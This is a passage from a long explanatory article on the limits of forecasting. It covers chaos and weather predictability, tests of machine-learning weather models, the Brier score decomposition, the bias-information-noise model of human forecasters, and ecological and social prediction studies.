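According to Judt, the early estimate that forecast errors double in five days fell as models became more realistic, and has been between 1.2 and 1.7 days for the last two decades or so. Estimates of predictability still depend on how models treat clouds. When Selz and colleagues replaced their random cloud scheme with a conventional one, the simulated weather stayed predictable for 5 to 10% longer, though only when the initial uncertainty was small. Craig and Selz compared both kinds of scheme with a global simulation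 on a 2.5-kilometre grid, and found that the conventional scheme greatly underestimated how far the runs had spread apart after 12 hours.

Zhang and colleagues tried to check for this by repeating one pair of runs in a second model, a US system with a 3-kilometre grid and different equations for clouds and air movement. The errors grew at much the same rate as in ECMWF's model, which is reassuring about the first ten days. But computing demands limited the test to that one pair, and it stopped on day 10, several days before the limit it was meant to help confirm. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methodology and the experiments in a published comment, according to *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

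Future models could move the estimate in either direction. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that finer models will contain more small-scale instability, so errors would grow faster and the present estimate would be too optimistic. They also say that processes missing from today's models could make the atmosphere more predictable. For instance, neither Judt's model nor the US model included a changing ocean, so they could not show whether the ocean's slower movements make weather easier to predict.

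Nobody can test the intrinsic limit directly, because that would require rerunning the real atmosphere from a slightly different state. Actual forecasts can show that an estimate of the limit is too short. For example, if forecasts of daily weather in the middle latitudes regularly scored above 0.6 at 20 days, the two-week limit would be wrong. But a failure to reach 20 days would not prove the limit right, since forecasters might need better models or measurements.

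## Have machine-learning weather models moved the limit?

All the estimates of the intrinsic limit so far come from models that solve the equations of physics. Machine-learning models, which learn from past weather instead, now match or beat them at ordinary forecasting. Vonich and Hakim (2026) used one in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* to produce skilful forecasts more than 30 days long, about twice the conventional two-week limit. But they chose each forecast's starting state using the weather that followed, and other researchers have found that such models handle very small errors unrealistically.

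### How the models forecast

A conventional model calculates how the air, heat and moisture will change over the next few seconds or minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of the forecast. A machine-learning model instead uses a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produces by combining observations with a conventional model. In training, the network receives the weather at one moment and predicts the weather some hours later. A program compares the prediction with ERA5, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across about 40 years of records.

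To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own prediction as the next input. Google DeepMind's GraphCast uses two states six hours apart to predict the state six hours later, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Pangu-Weather has four separate networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. It is designed to take 24-hour steps wherever possible and use shorter ones only to cover the remaining hours, because longer steps give more accurate forecasts.

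*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. This surprised many meteorologists. A neural network fits a smooth rule for how weather changes, and can apply what it learned from storms in one region to another. A 1994 estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records assumed a different method, in which forecasters look for a past day almost identical to today and copy what followed.

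### Choosing the start with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim wanted to know how much better GraphCast's forecasts would be if they started from a better initial condition. They used dates in 2020, which was not in GraphCast's training data. For each date, they ran a two-day forecast from the ERA5 state, compared it with ERA5 at every six-hour step, and combined the errors into a single number, the loss L. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, so a computer can work backwards through the chain and calculate how L would change if any number in the starting state were slightly larger. They then changed all those numbers a little in the direction that reduces L:

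new start = old start − η × (slope of L with respect to the start)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of each change. Developers also use this method, gradient descent, to train neural networks, but Vonich and Hakim kept GraphCast's weights fixed and adjusted its input. After 100 rounds, they lengthened the forecast by three days and continued from the improved starting state, repeating this up to 14 days. They extended the forecast in stages because the error over a long period depends on the starting state in a complicated way, and a search over the whole period at once tends to get stuck.

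They did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of the year. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. The adjustments were about as large as weather services' typical errors in estimating the current state of the atmosphere.

For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim extended the search to 32 days, the most their graphics processor's memory allowed. These searches needed more than the roughly seven significant digits used in the 14-day searches, because GraphCast doubles a small difference about once a day, which multiplies it roughly a billion times over 30 days. The resulting forecasts kept an anomaly correlation above the usual 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and were statistically distinguishable from ordinary forecasts until day 33.

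Almost all of that skill falls within the 32 days of weather that Vonich and Hakim used to choose the starting states. A forecaster on 1 March doesn't have the weather for the rest of March. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and leave the question of whether such starting states could be found in real time to future research. They also tried adding the average of all 732 adjustments to every starting state, which requires no knowledge of the weather after any particular date. This reduced the loss by only 1 to 2% over 30 days.

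Vonich and Hakim then ran Pangu-Weather from the same adjusted starts. The average reduction in its error peaked at 21% on day 4, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some of its forecasts got worse. The test put Pangu-Weather at a disadvantage, because it could use only one of the two adjusted states and needed them converted to a finer grid. Still, their earlier study of the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest had found similar improvements in both models, which suggested that the adjustments mainly corrected the starting state. The larger sample suggests that the adjustments also compensated for faults in GraphCast.

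Vonich and Hakim nonetheless argue that the atmosphere may be predictable for longer than two weeks. They reason that if errors in small eddies and clouds always spoil the large-scale forecast within that time, no starting state should give a good month-long forecast. GraphCast makes good month-long forecasts from some starting states even though its grid is far too coarse to include clouds, so they suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

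But the existence of a good starting state is weak evidence about the intrinsic limit as meteorologists usually define it. If the atmosphere is deterministic, its exact state on 1 March leads to the exact weather of 31 March, however chaotic it is. The usual limit depends on how fast a slightly wrong start leads to a completely wrong forecast. Vonich and Hakim instead define the limit as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. A starting state in GraphCast consists of about 10.8 million numbers, so a search that uses the later weather has many ways to cancel errors the model would otherwise make during the forecast.

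### Small errors that grow too slowly

A model can be used to measure the intrinsic limit only if it amplifies very small errors as the atmosphere does. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, the physics-based model that Selz and his colleagues had used to study the effect of better measurements. They ran each model five times with slightly different initial conditions, starting from 26 June 2021, a day of strong thunderstorms over North America.

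When the differences were as large as ECMWF's real uncertainty, the two models behaved fairly similarly. The differences shrank in Pangu-Weather during the first day, then grew at close to the same rate as in ICON. After three days, they had about half as much energy as in ICON.

Selz and Craig then made the starting differences a thousand times smaller. In ICON, they grew extremely fast for the first few hours and then slowed, as the real butterfly effect predicts. In Pangu-Weather, their energy only roughly tripled in three days, about the same growth factor as for the large differences, and ended up about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. The Pangu-Weather runs also differed most in nearly the same places whether the starting differences were large or tiny. In ICON, those places were mostly different, because tiny errors grow through clouds and large ones through the large-scale flow.

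If the atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. A workshop presentation by Selz and colleagues reports that GraphCast and two other models also incorrectly suggest infinite predictability.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested six machine-learning models with very different designs to check whether a particular network design was the problem. Some models showed none of the six features of the butterfly effect that they looked for. In others, small errors did grow fast early on, but this growth came from numerical noise, and in some models it depended on whether the program ran on an ordinary processor or a graphics chip. The atmosphere's sensitivity can't depend on the chip, so this growth isn't evidence about the weather. Selz and Craig think the training data probably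 caused this failure, since the size and design of the models made little difference.

Most of those models give a single forecast for each starting state. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer probabilistic models, which use random noise to generate many forecasts. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of these differences at small scales.

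Their evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a neural network with conventional equations. For weather features about 400 kilometres across, its forecasts began too similar and did not spread apart as expected. In the other three models, the differences between forecasts at that scale were already near their maximum at the start, so the test could not show whether smaller differences would have grown quickly.

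The two studies by Selz and Craig and the one by Chen and colleagues all used the same starting date, 26 June 2021. Hassanzadeh and colleagues provide some evidence that the finding doesn't depend on that date. They started Pangu-Weather and a similar network of their own once a month through 2020 and 2021, and found the same slow growth of tiny errors in both when the models took 24-hour steps.

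### Better forecasts from coarser data

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the missing butterfly effect and the models' unexpected accuracy to coarse-graining, which means leaving small or fast details out of the training data. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, and most networks are trained on snapshots of it taken 6 to 24 hours apart. A thunderstorm can form and die between two snapshots. The networks can still learn how thunderstorms affect larger weather systems on average, but they don't represent the individual storms in which a tiny error could grow.

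They tested this explanation on Lorenz 96, another of Lorenz's simplified models. It has 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale processes. A computer can record all of these variables, which is impossible for the real atmosphere. The team trained networks of the same design on either the slow variables alone or all the variables, using intervals of one, five or ten time steps of the original simulation.

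The network with the coarsest data behaved like today's weather models. It forecast the slow variables well, and its small errors grew at a steady rate regardless of their size. Its Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about an eighth of the true system's. The network with complete data reproduced the true exponent fairly well and showed something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

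The team also trained networks to run the weather backwards, predicting an earlier state from a later one. This should be practically impossible in the real atmosphere. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences, so a calculation that runs backwards magnifies every tiny error, fastest at the smallest scales. Yet a network trained on ERA5 made useful predictions 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. In Lorenz 96, networks trained on coarse data could also predict the past, while the backward predictions of the network with complete data blew up. The weather networks' backward skill therefore suggests that their training data lack many of the processes that make real weather irreversible.

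Hassanzadeh and colleagues made a similar comparison using Pangu-Weather, a leading weather model, without retraining it. They ran each of its four networks continuously, including the 1-hour and 3-hour ones that forecasters normally use only to fill gaps. As the time step shrank from 24 hours to 1 hour, small errors grew faster and began to spread from small scales to large ones, but the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

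Part of that fall may come from the number of forecast steps, since each step can add a new error. A two-day forecast takes two steps with the 24-hour network and 48 with the 1-hour one. The Lorenz 96 experiments suggest that the number of steps does not explain everything, since networks trained only on the slow variables still lacked the butterfly effect at the shortest step. But Pangu-Weather provides no such comparison for the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that its 1-hour network has the real butterfly effect. At the smallest scales, the network produced more variation than ERA5 contains, and early error growth was not always strongest where it was raining, whereas in physics-based models it is.

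If coarse-graining is the explanation, the property that helps GraphCast forecast also makes it unsuitable for measuring the intrinsic limit. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that the models may forecast well without reproducing fast small-scale error growth because that growth matters little for large-scale weather. The evidence against their view comes largely from physics-based simulations, which also have faults. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that disagreeing with such a simulation doesn't by itself make a machine-learning model wrong.

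### Wrong start or wrong model?

When a forecast fails, it is often hard to tell whether the starting state or the model was at fault, because changing either can correct the forecast. Suppose it is 10°C today and will be 13°C tomorrow. A faulty model that always adds 2 degrees forecasts 12°C, which is one degree too low. The forecast would be right if the model added 3 degrees, but also if it started from 11°C, which is the wrong temperature for today.

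Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, found the same ambiguity in GraphCast. For each of 36 dates in 2017, they left the ERA5 starting conditions unchanged and adjusted the model separately. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, roughly 0.25% of the number of weights in GraphCast, reduced the error at ten days by 86%. Adjusting only the starting conditions for the same dates gave a similar improvement. When they adjusted both together, GraphCast's average error over the ten days fell by between 74% and 80%, whether they favoured changes to the model or to the starting conditions. They therefore could not tell from the improvement how much of the original error came from each.

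They then used Pangu-Weather to check changes to the starting state. In the temperature example, a second model that correctly adds 3 degrees would forecast 14°C from the false start, which is worse than its forecast from the true one, and this would reveal that the start was wrong. In the experiment, the program accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the ten-day forecasts of both models. If a change helped only GraphCast, the program rejected it and adjusted GraphCast's weights instead.

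| | Without a referee | With Pangu-Weather as referee |
|---|---|---|
| Error reduction in GraphCast from the new start alone | 79% | 31% |
| Error reduction in Pangu-Weather from the new start alone | 14% | 21% |
| Average gap between the two models (percentage points, from unrounded figures) | 64 | 10 |
| Error reduction in GraphCast from the new start and model corrections together | 79% | 75% |

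With the referee, most of the improvement came from the model corrections instead, and the new starting states helped Pangu-Weather's forecasts more. Much of the apparent improvement in the starting state therefore seems to have compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

However, Pangu-Weather was used both to judge the changes and to test them, so its 21% is not independent confirmation. Two models can also share a fault. If both wrongly added 2 degrees, both would forecast better from the false starting temperature of 11°C. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were both trained on ERA5, and the experiment also scored them against ERA5, so an error in that record could go unnoticed.

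The model corrections did not improve GraphCast in general either. Without the matching new starting conditions, they improved the forecast by 7% on day 1 but made it 9% worse on day 5. When Vonich and Hakim allowed a separate model correction for each day of the forecast, the loss over the ten days fell by 87%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting conditions alone. A search with that much freedom may fit the known weather without correcting any real error. Vonich and Hakim write that they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. They now also doubt their earlier reading of the 30-day result as evidence for a longer intrinsic limit.

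### Better forecasts and the intrinsic limit

There is strong evidence that machine learning has improved ordinary forecasts. Many groups have tested the models on years outside their training data, and leading weather centres have begun to use them. The models do less well with extreme weather unlike any in their training data, and some blur small features. In the test by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, even Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network stopped giving useful forecasts after 9.3 days. That is well within the conventional limit, so the gains could come from reduced forecaster error.

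There is also good evidence that, in hindsight, researchers can find starting states from which GraphCast follows the real weather for weeks. The search succeeded for all 732 starting times, and Vonich and Hakim got similar results in 12 cases with a different reconstruction of past weather. They also checked that the forecasts had not scored well merely by becoming smoother. It is less clear whether these starting states describe the atmosphere more accurately. In their favour, the average adjustment strengthens the tropical circulation, and weather-balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of that circulation too weak. But the small improvement in Pangu-Weather and the referee experiment suggest that much of each adjustment applies only to GraphCast.

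None of these experiments shows that the intrinsic limit is longer than physics-based models suggest. It could be longer, because those estimates depend on how the models treat clouds, but a search that uses the later weather can't settle the question. Vonich and Hakim propose trying their starting states in physics-based models. This would be a harder test if the model simulated thunderclouds directly. It would be even more convincing if a method chose its starting states from the observations available at the time and then regularly predicted day-to-day weather three or four weeks ahead.

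## Can a forecaster's record show how much of the error was unavoidable?

Meteorologists can estimate an intrinsic limit because they can run their models of the atmosphere twice. Someone who predicts elections, or whether a software change will break something, usually has only a list of past forecasts and their outcomes. Such a list can show that one forecaster is better than another and reveal some kinds of forecaster error. But estimating how much error the best possible forecaster would still make requires a further assumption, which the list can't confirm.

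### The Brier score

The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. Each forecast scores (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. Giving an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25.

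The score depends heavily on the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that someone who always quotes the correct base rate b, meaning how often such events happen, scores b(1 − b) on average. That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time, but only 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. On an equal mix of the two, quoting base rates scores 0.149. A forecaster who perfectly predicts which rare events will happen, but knows only the base rate for the others, still scores about 0.125, so the average hardly reflects that skill.

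In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Take all the occasions on which a forecaster said p, and let q be the fraction of them on which the event happened. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. The average score on those occasions is

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If ȳ is the base rate, the average of q(1 − q) over all occasions equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the average of (q − ȳ)². So

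Brier score = average of (p − q)² − average of (q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Murphy called the three parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is zero if the forecaster is calibrated, which means that events happen as often as forecast at every probability, so that those forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. Despite the name, a large reliability term is bad. Resolution is large if the forecasts sort the occasions into groups in which the event happens at very different rates, and a larger resolution term lowers the score.

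The "uncertainty" term is the variance of the outcomes, which equals the score of someone who always quotes the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore treats it as a benchmark that a useful forecast should beat. Despite its name, the term doesn't measure how much of the error was unavoidable. Suppose someone has to say whether the sun will be up at randomly chosen minutes of the year. The base rate is about one half, so Murphy's uncertainty is close to its maximum of 0.25, yet anyone with an almanac can get nearly every answer right.

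### Measuring against the true chances

To find the unavoidable part, one has to compare the forecasts with the true chances. Let π be the probability of the event given everything that the best-informed forecaster could know. The same algebra, with π in place of q, gives

expected Brier score = average of π(1 − π) + average of (p − π)²

The first term is the intrinsic unpredictability, the uncertainty that remains even for the best-informed forecaster. The second is the forecaster error, the squared distance between the probabilities of the forecaster being judged and those of the best-informed forecaster.

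Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.8 on half the days and 0.4 on the rest, so it rains on 60% of days. The ideal forecaster says 0.8 and 0.4, and scores 0.16 on the wetter days and 0.24 on the others, or 0.20 on average. A second forecaster always says 0.6. A third says 1.0 on the wetter days and 0.2 on the others.

| Forecaster | Expected score | Chance left | Forecaster error | Reliability | Resolution | Murphy's uncertainty |
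|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Always says 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Says 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The last two forecasters have the same score but different faults. The one who always says 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the two kinds of day apart. The one who says 1.0 and 0.2 can tell them apart perfectly but is overconfident.

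Overconfidence is the easier fault to correct. A long record will show that it rains on only 80% of the days forecast at 1.0, so anyone reading it can replace 1.0 with 0.8, and likewise 0.2 with 0.4. This doesn't help a forecaster who always says 0.6, because there is only one group of days to relabel. As the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain, statistical correction can improve reliability but not resolution. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove the same for every score that rewards honest probabilities, including the logarithmic penalty.

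### Why a record gives only an upper bound

The rain example works because it states the true chances, whereas a real record contains only forecasts and outcomes. Suppose it rains on 80% of the days that a forecaster puts at 0.8. Each of those days may have had an 80% chance of rain, in which case nobody could have forecast better. Or rain may have been certain on 80% of them and impossible on the rest, and a measurement that nobody took would have shown which days were which. The record would look the same in both cases, so no statistical method could tell them apart from the record alone. Yet the unavoidable part of the score on those days is 0.16 in the first case and zero in the second.

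The record provides an upper bound on the unavoidable error. Forecaster error can't be negative, so the unavoidable part can't be larger than any forecaster's expected score on the same questions. The best forecaster so far provides the tightest bound, and a better one can lower it later.

The bound applies to expected scores, though, and actual scores include luck. If the ideal forecaster says 0.8 on ten days and it rains on all of them, the score is 0.04 instead of the expected 0.16. The winner of a large tournament has probably been lucky as well as skilful, so the winning score may be lower than anyone could achieve in the long run.

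*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows how to bound the effect of luck on a comparison between forecasters without knowing the true chances. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores over N questions is at most δ/√N. For a typical difference of 0.1 and 100 questions, the bound is 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. In the two tournaments the paper describes as using the Brier score, first and third place were less than 0.01 apart. In the rain example, the expected gap between the ideal forecaster and the one who always says 0.6 would reach two standard deviations after about 100 days.

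Correcting a forecaster's calibration tightens the bound, but only if the correction comes from different data. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, splitting the score of a limited record gives too optimistic an estimate of the best score that recalibration could achieve. In an extreme case, a rain forecaster never gives the same probability twice, so each group of days with the same forecast contains only one day. The frequency of rain in each group is then either 0% or 100%, and "correcting" every forecast to match gives a perfect score of zero.

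Mistakes in recording outcomes have the opposite effect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* says that incorrect or ambiguous answers are a practical problem in forecasting data. If 3% of the answers are wrong, a forecaster who predicts every real outcome with certainty scores 0.03, and that error could be mistaken for chance.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, learn more from a tournament record by assuming a model of how people forecast. In their model, an event happens if the sum of all the signals relevant to it, past and future, is positive. A forecaster picks up some of these signals and some irrelevant ones. Bias means reading the signals too high or too low on average. Information measures how closely the forecaster's reading follows the true sum, from 0 for none to 1 for omniscience. Noise is variation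 in the reading unrelated to the outcome.

They illustrate information, noise and bias with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Without information, the right answer is 0.25. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 0 or 0.5, and this variation reflects information. A forecaster who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one also says 0 or 0.5, but that variation is noise. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 0.36, which is bias.

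Separating bias, noise and lack of information in real forecasts requires assuming that the signals follow a normal distribution, that forecasters in the same group are alike on average, and that the questions are independent and share a base rate. Forecasters must also be unaware of their own bias and noise, because if they allowed for them, their forecasts would look like those of a careful person with less information. Satopää and colleagues found in simulations that moderate violations of the normality and independence assumptions did little harm.

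They applied the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters predicted, for example, whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The organisers gave some forecasters training in probability and put some in teams. Each year they moved the top 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. The main analysis uses forecasts made 30 days before each question closed.

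Untrained individuals had an average Brier score of 0.19 and superforecasters 0.08 on the same 140 questions. Estimated information was 0.32 for the individuals and 0.60 for the superforecasters, and estimated noise was 1.02 and 0.28. In the model, about half of the superforecasters' improvement over the individuals came from less noise, a third from less bias and a sixth from more information. Probability training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to reduce bias.

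Satopää and colleagues also estimate how much an ordinary group could gain from perfect forecasting. Removing noise would eliminate roughly 50% of the Brier score, removing bias 25%, and supplying full information the remaining 25%. We cannot conclude from this that at most a quarter of the error was unavoidable.

These percentages are averages over the six possible orders of removing the three faults. The unavoidable error is what remains after everything avoidable has gone, so only the orders that put information last are relevant. In an example from the paper's appendix, a forecaster randomly says 0 or 1 about an event with an even chance and scores 0.5. Removing the noise lowers the score to 0.25, and full information then removes the other 0.25. If the information comes first, it doesn't change the score, because the noise swamps it. The average of the two orders therefore credits information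 with only 0.125, half the unavoidable error.

In the tournament figures, too, removing bias and noise from the untrained individuals' forecasts would leave more than half of their expected score, which would fall from about 0.245 to 0.13 according to the paper's formula. This estimate is rough because the formula's starting value of 0.245 is well above the 0.19 they actually scored.

Some of the remaining error is avoidable too. Full information in this model includes signals that don't exist yet when the forecast is made, so the model treats a document the forecaster failed to read and a coup nobody has planned yet as the same kind of missing information. If its assumptions hold, the model gives the bias and noise as a minimum for forecaster error, but it can't divide the rest into what someone could have found out and what nobody could have.

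Satopää and colleagues suggest using the superforecasters' results as a rough guide to what humans can achieve in such a tournament. Better forecasters could still make smaller errors. About ten days before questions closed, the superforecasters were more biased than ordinary teams. The researchers suspect that some superforecasters rounded small probabilities down to zero to improve their chance of winning.

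In a follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that simple averaging of forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and make better use of information. A crowd forecast may therefore set a tighter upper bound on the unavoidable error than any member's own forecast.

### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

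If two forecasters answer the same questions at the same time, the unavoidable part of the score is the same for both, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. The remaining gap is due to differences in forecaster error, apart from luck. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that such a paired comparison can detect gaps that separate margins of error for the two scores would miss. But the comparison cannot be used to measure the unavoidable part, because the subtraction removes it.

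In most tournaments, people choose which questions to answer, so researchers adjust for difficulty. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the crowd's median forecast on the same question at that time from each forecast's score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adjusts the Brier score by subtracting an estimate of the question's difficulty and adding back the average difficulty. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) counts a question as hard if the average forecast of several AI systems is close to an even split between the possible answers.

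Forecasting difficulty also changes with lead time, so *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the forecast implied by a prediction market as a rough measure of how predictable an event is at each moment.

These adjustments are useful for ranking forecasters, but using any of them to measure unavoidable error also requires assuming that the crowd is uncertain only where the best possible forecaster would be too. An easy question looks hard if everyone overlooks the same public document, and a measure based on the crowd's uncertainty rates a question as easy when everyone is confident and wrong.

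Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven language models 40 questions from the prediction market Manifold. The choice of question explained 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, and the choice of model explained 0.5%. In two other sets of 40 questions, the choice of question explained 77% and 61%.

This doesn't mean that 85% of the error was unavoidable. If all seven models give an event a 70% chance, they all score 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and the calculation attributes that difference to the question. It does the same with any mistake that all seven models make. Jenkins and Cardei warn that seven models are too few to estimate the model's share well.

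Their main experiment shows how hindsight can make events look more foreseeable than they were. They gave the models increasingly detailed briefings, written by another AI, and recorded the probability the models assigned to what happened. On average, that probability rose from 0.52 to 0.69 when the writer knew the outcome but was told not to state it, and only to 0.57 when the writer didn't know. A check of the first set of briefings had found open hints of the outcome in fewer than 2% of cases. Jenkins and Cardei could not tell whether the informed writer had selected evidence that pointed the right way or the uninformed one had lacked facts that emerged late. In either case, someone who assembles the evidence after an event may overestimate how much a forecaster could have known.

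### Forecast limits from models

Like meteorologists, ecologists can rerun a model of the system they study, such as a forest, though not the system itself. In *The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited*, Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) distinguish three limits on how far ahead a forecast is good enough. The potential limit comes from comparing a model with its own simulations, as in an identical-twin experiment. The relative limit is the lead time at which real forecasts stop beating a simple benchmark, such as the long-run average. The absolute limit is the lead time at which the error exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance.

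They illustrate the potential limit with a simple model of one species' population. They ran it 1,000 times over 25 generations, with small random changes in the growth rate and in the number of individuals the environment can support. From one starting point, the forecast stopped beating the long-run distribution after 9 generations. Over many starting points, the average limit was 22 generations when they averaged the scores before finding the limit, and 16 when they found a limit for each run and averaged the limits. The runs varied so much that neither average is a good guide to a single forecast.

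For the absolute limit, the researchers used a forest model to predict tree height at 269 sites near Freiburg in Germany. Foresters sort stands of trees into yield classes by how much timber the stands produce, and the researchers allowed an error of one class. By that standard, the average forecast for Douglas fir failed at the start of the simulation. Allowing an error of two classes would have extended the limit for three of the five species to the end of the simulated period. The absolute limit therefore depends on how much error the user can tolerate as well as on the forest.

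The relative limit varied widely even within one patch of soil. At a station in France, a neural network's forecasts of surface temperature beat the historical average for only six hours, while those for the deepest layer tested did so for about 11 days. For soil moisture, the limit was about three days at the surface and 20 days just below it. Small differences in the soil's starting state tend to shrink, since the weather soon drives the soil towards the same condition. Uncertainty about the weather therefore matters more than uncertainty about the starting state, and chaos in the soil doesn't explain why the forecasts fail. A forecast that has lost its skill during a change of season can regain it later.

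Wesselkamp and colleagues treat the relative limit as a lower estimate of predictability and the potential limit as an upper one. The gap between the two roughly indicates how much forecasts could improve, but only if the model behaves like the real ecosystem. They stress that all their limits depend on the model and are not true limits of predictability.

### Repeating the situation

The most direct way to find a true chance is to repeat the same situation many times. If an event happens in 80 of 100 runs, its chance is about 80% for someone who knows only what the runs have in common. This is the true chance only if the runs are alike in everything the best forecaster could have known. If they differ in something a forecaster could have measured, the result again gives only an upper bound on the unavoidable part of the error.

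Historical events can't be rerun. Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US election, and Satopää and colleagues point out that nobody will ever know whether that number was wrong or, if it was, whether bias or noise was the cause. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the same difficulty in training AI forecasters, since the correct probability is unknown and there is only one timeline to learn from.

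Researchers can repeat events in a laboratory. Satopää and colleagues asked people to predict the moves of computer programs that played a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. One group saw about twice as many earlier rounds as the others. Another saw a record with random errors in a few moves, and a third saw one in which the errors always turned cooperation into betrayal. The model's estimates of information, noise and bias reflected these changes, though this was a small pilot study.

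Sociologists have come close to repeating history by letting separate groups start from the same position. Software developers can often get closer, because they can restore a test system to the same state before each run. If a change to a database breaks the test system in 3 runs out of 100, they can compare the logs of those runs with the rest to see what differed and whether a reviewer could have checked it beforehand.

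## How much of what happens to people and societies is unforeseeable?

Many consequences of an action depend on other people's choices. If renaming a database field takes a payment service down for an hour, the damage depends on how many customers come back later, whether one of them posts an angry message, and how many people share it. Meteorologists can calculate how an error in a wind estimate will grow because air obeys known equations. Social scientists have no such equations for people's choices, so they have to judge predictability from how accurate forecasts turn out to be, or by letting the same situation play out more than once.

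### A contest to predict children's lives

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report on the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The study was designed mainly to understand families with unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families when the child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They had also questioned teachers, visited homes and tested the children's vocabulary. The contest data up to age 9 contained 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

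The organisers chose six outcomes at age 15. The two child outcomes were grade point average (GPA), which runs from 1 to 4, and "grit", or perseverance. The two household outcomes were eviction and material hardship. The last two were whether the child's main carer had lost a job and whether they had taken part in job training. The organisers gave participants the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest back for scoring. This made the task easier than a real forecast, because participants could learn from children who had already turned 15. Valid submissions came from 160 teams.

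The score compares each team's errors with those of someone who gives every family the average outcome in the training data:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA and 0.03 for job loss. Salganik and Edin's slides, *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (2024), give 0.05 or 0.06 for the other three outcomes. A score of 0.19 for GPA means that the typical error was only about 10% smaller than it would have been from predicting the average GPA for every child. At a score of 0.05, the typical error was less than 3% smaller.

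Most of the 12,942 variables hardly helped. The organisers built a simple benchmark from four of them: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best submissions, many of which used complex machine learning, did only slightly better than this benchmark, and many others did worse.

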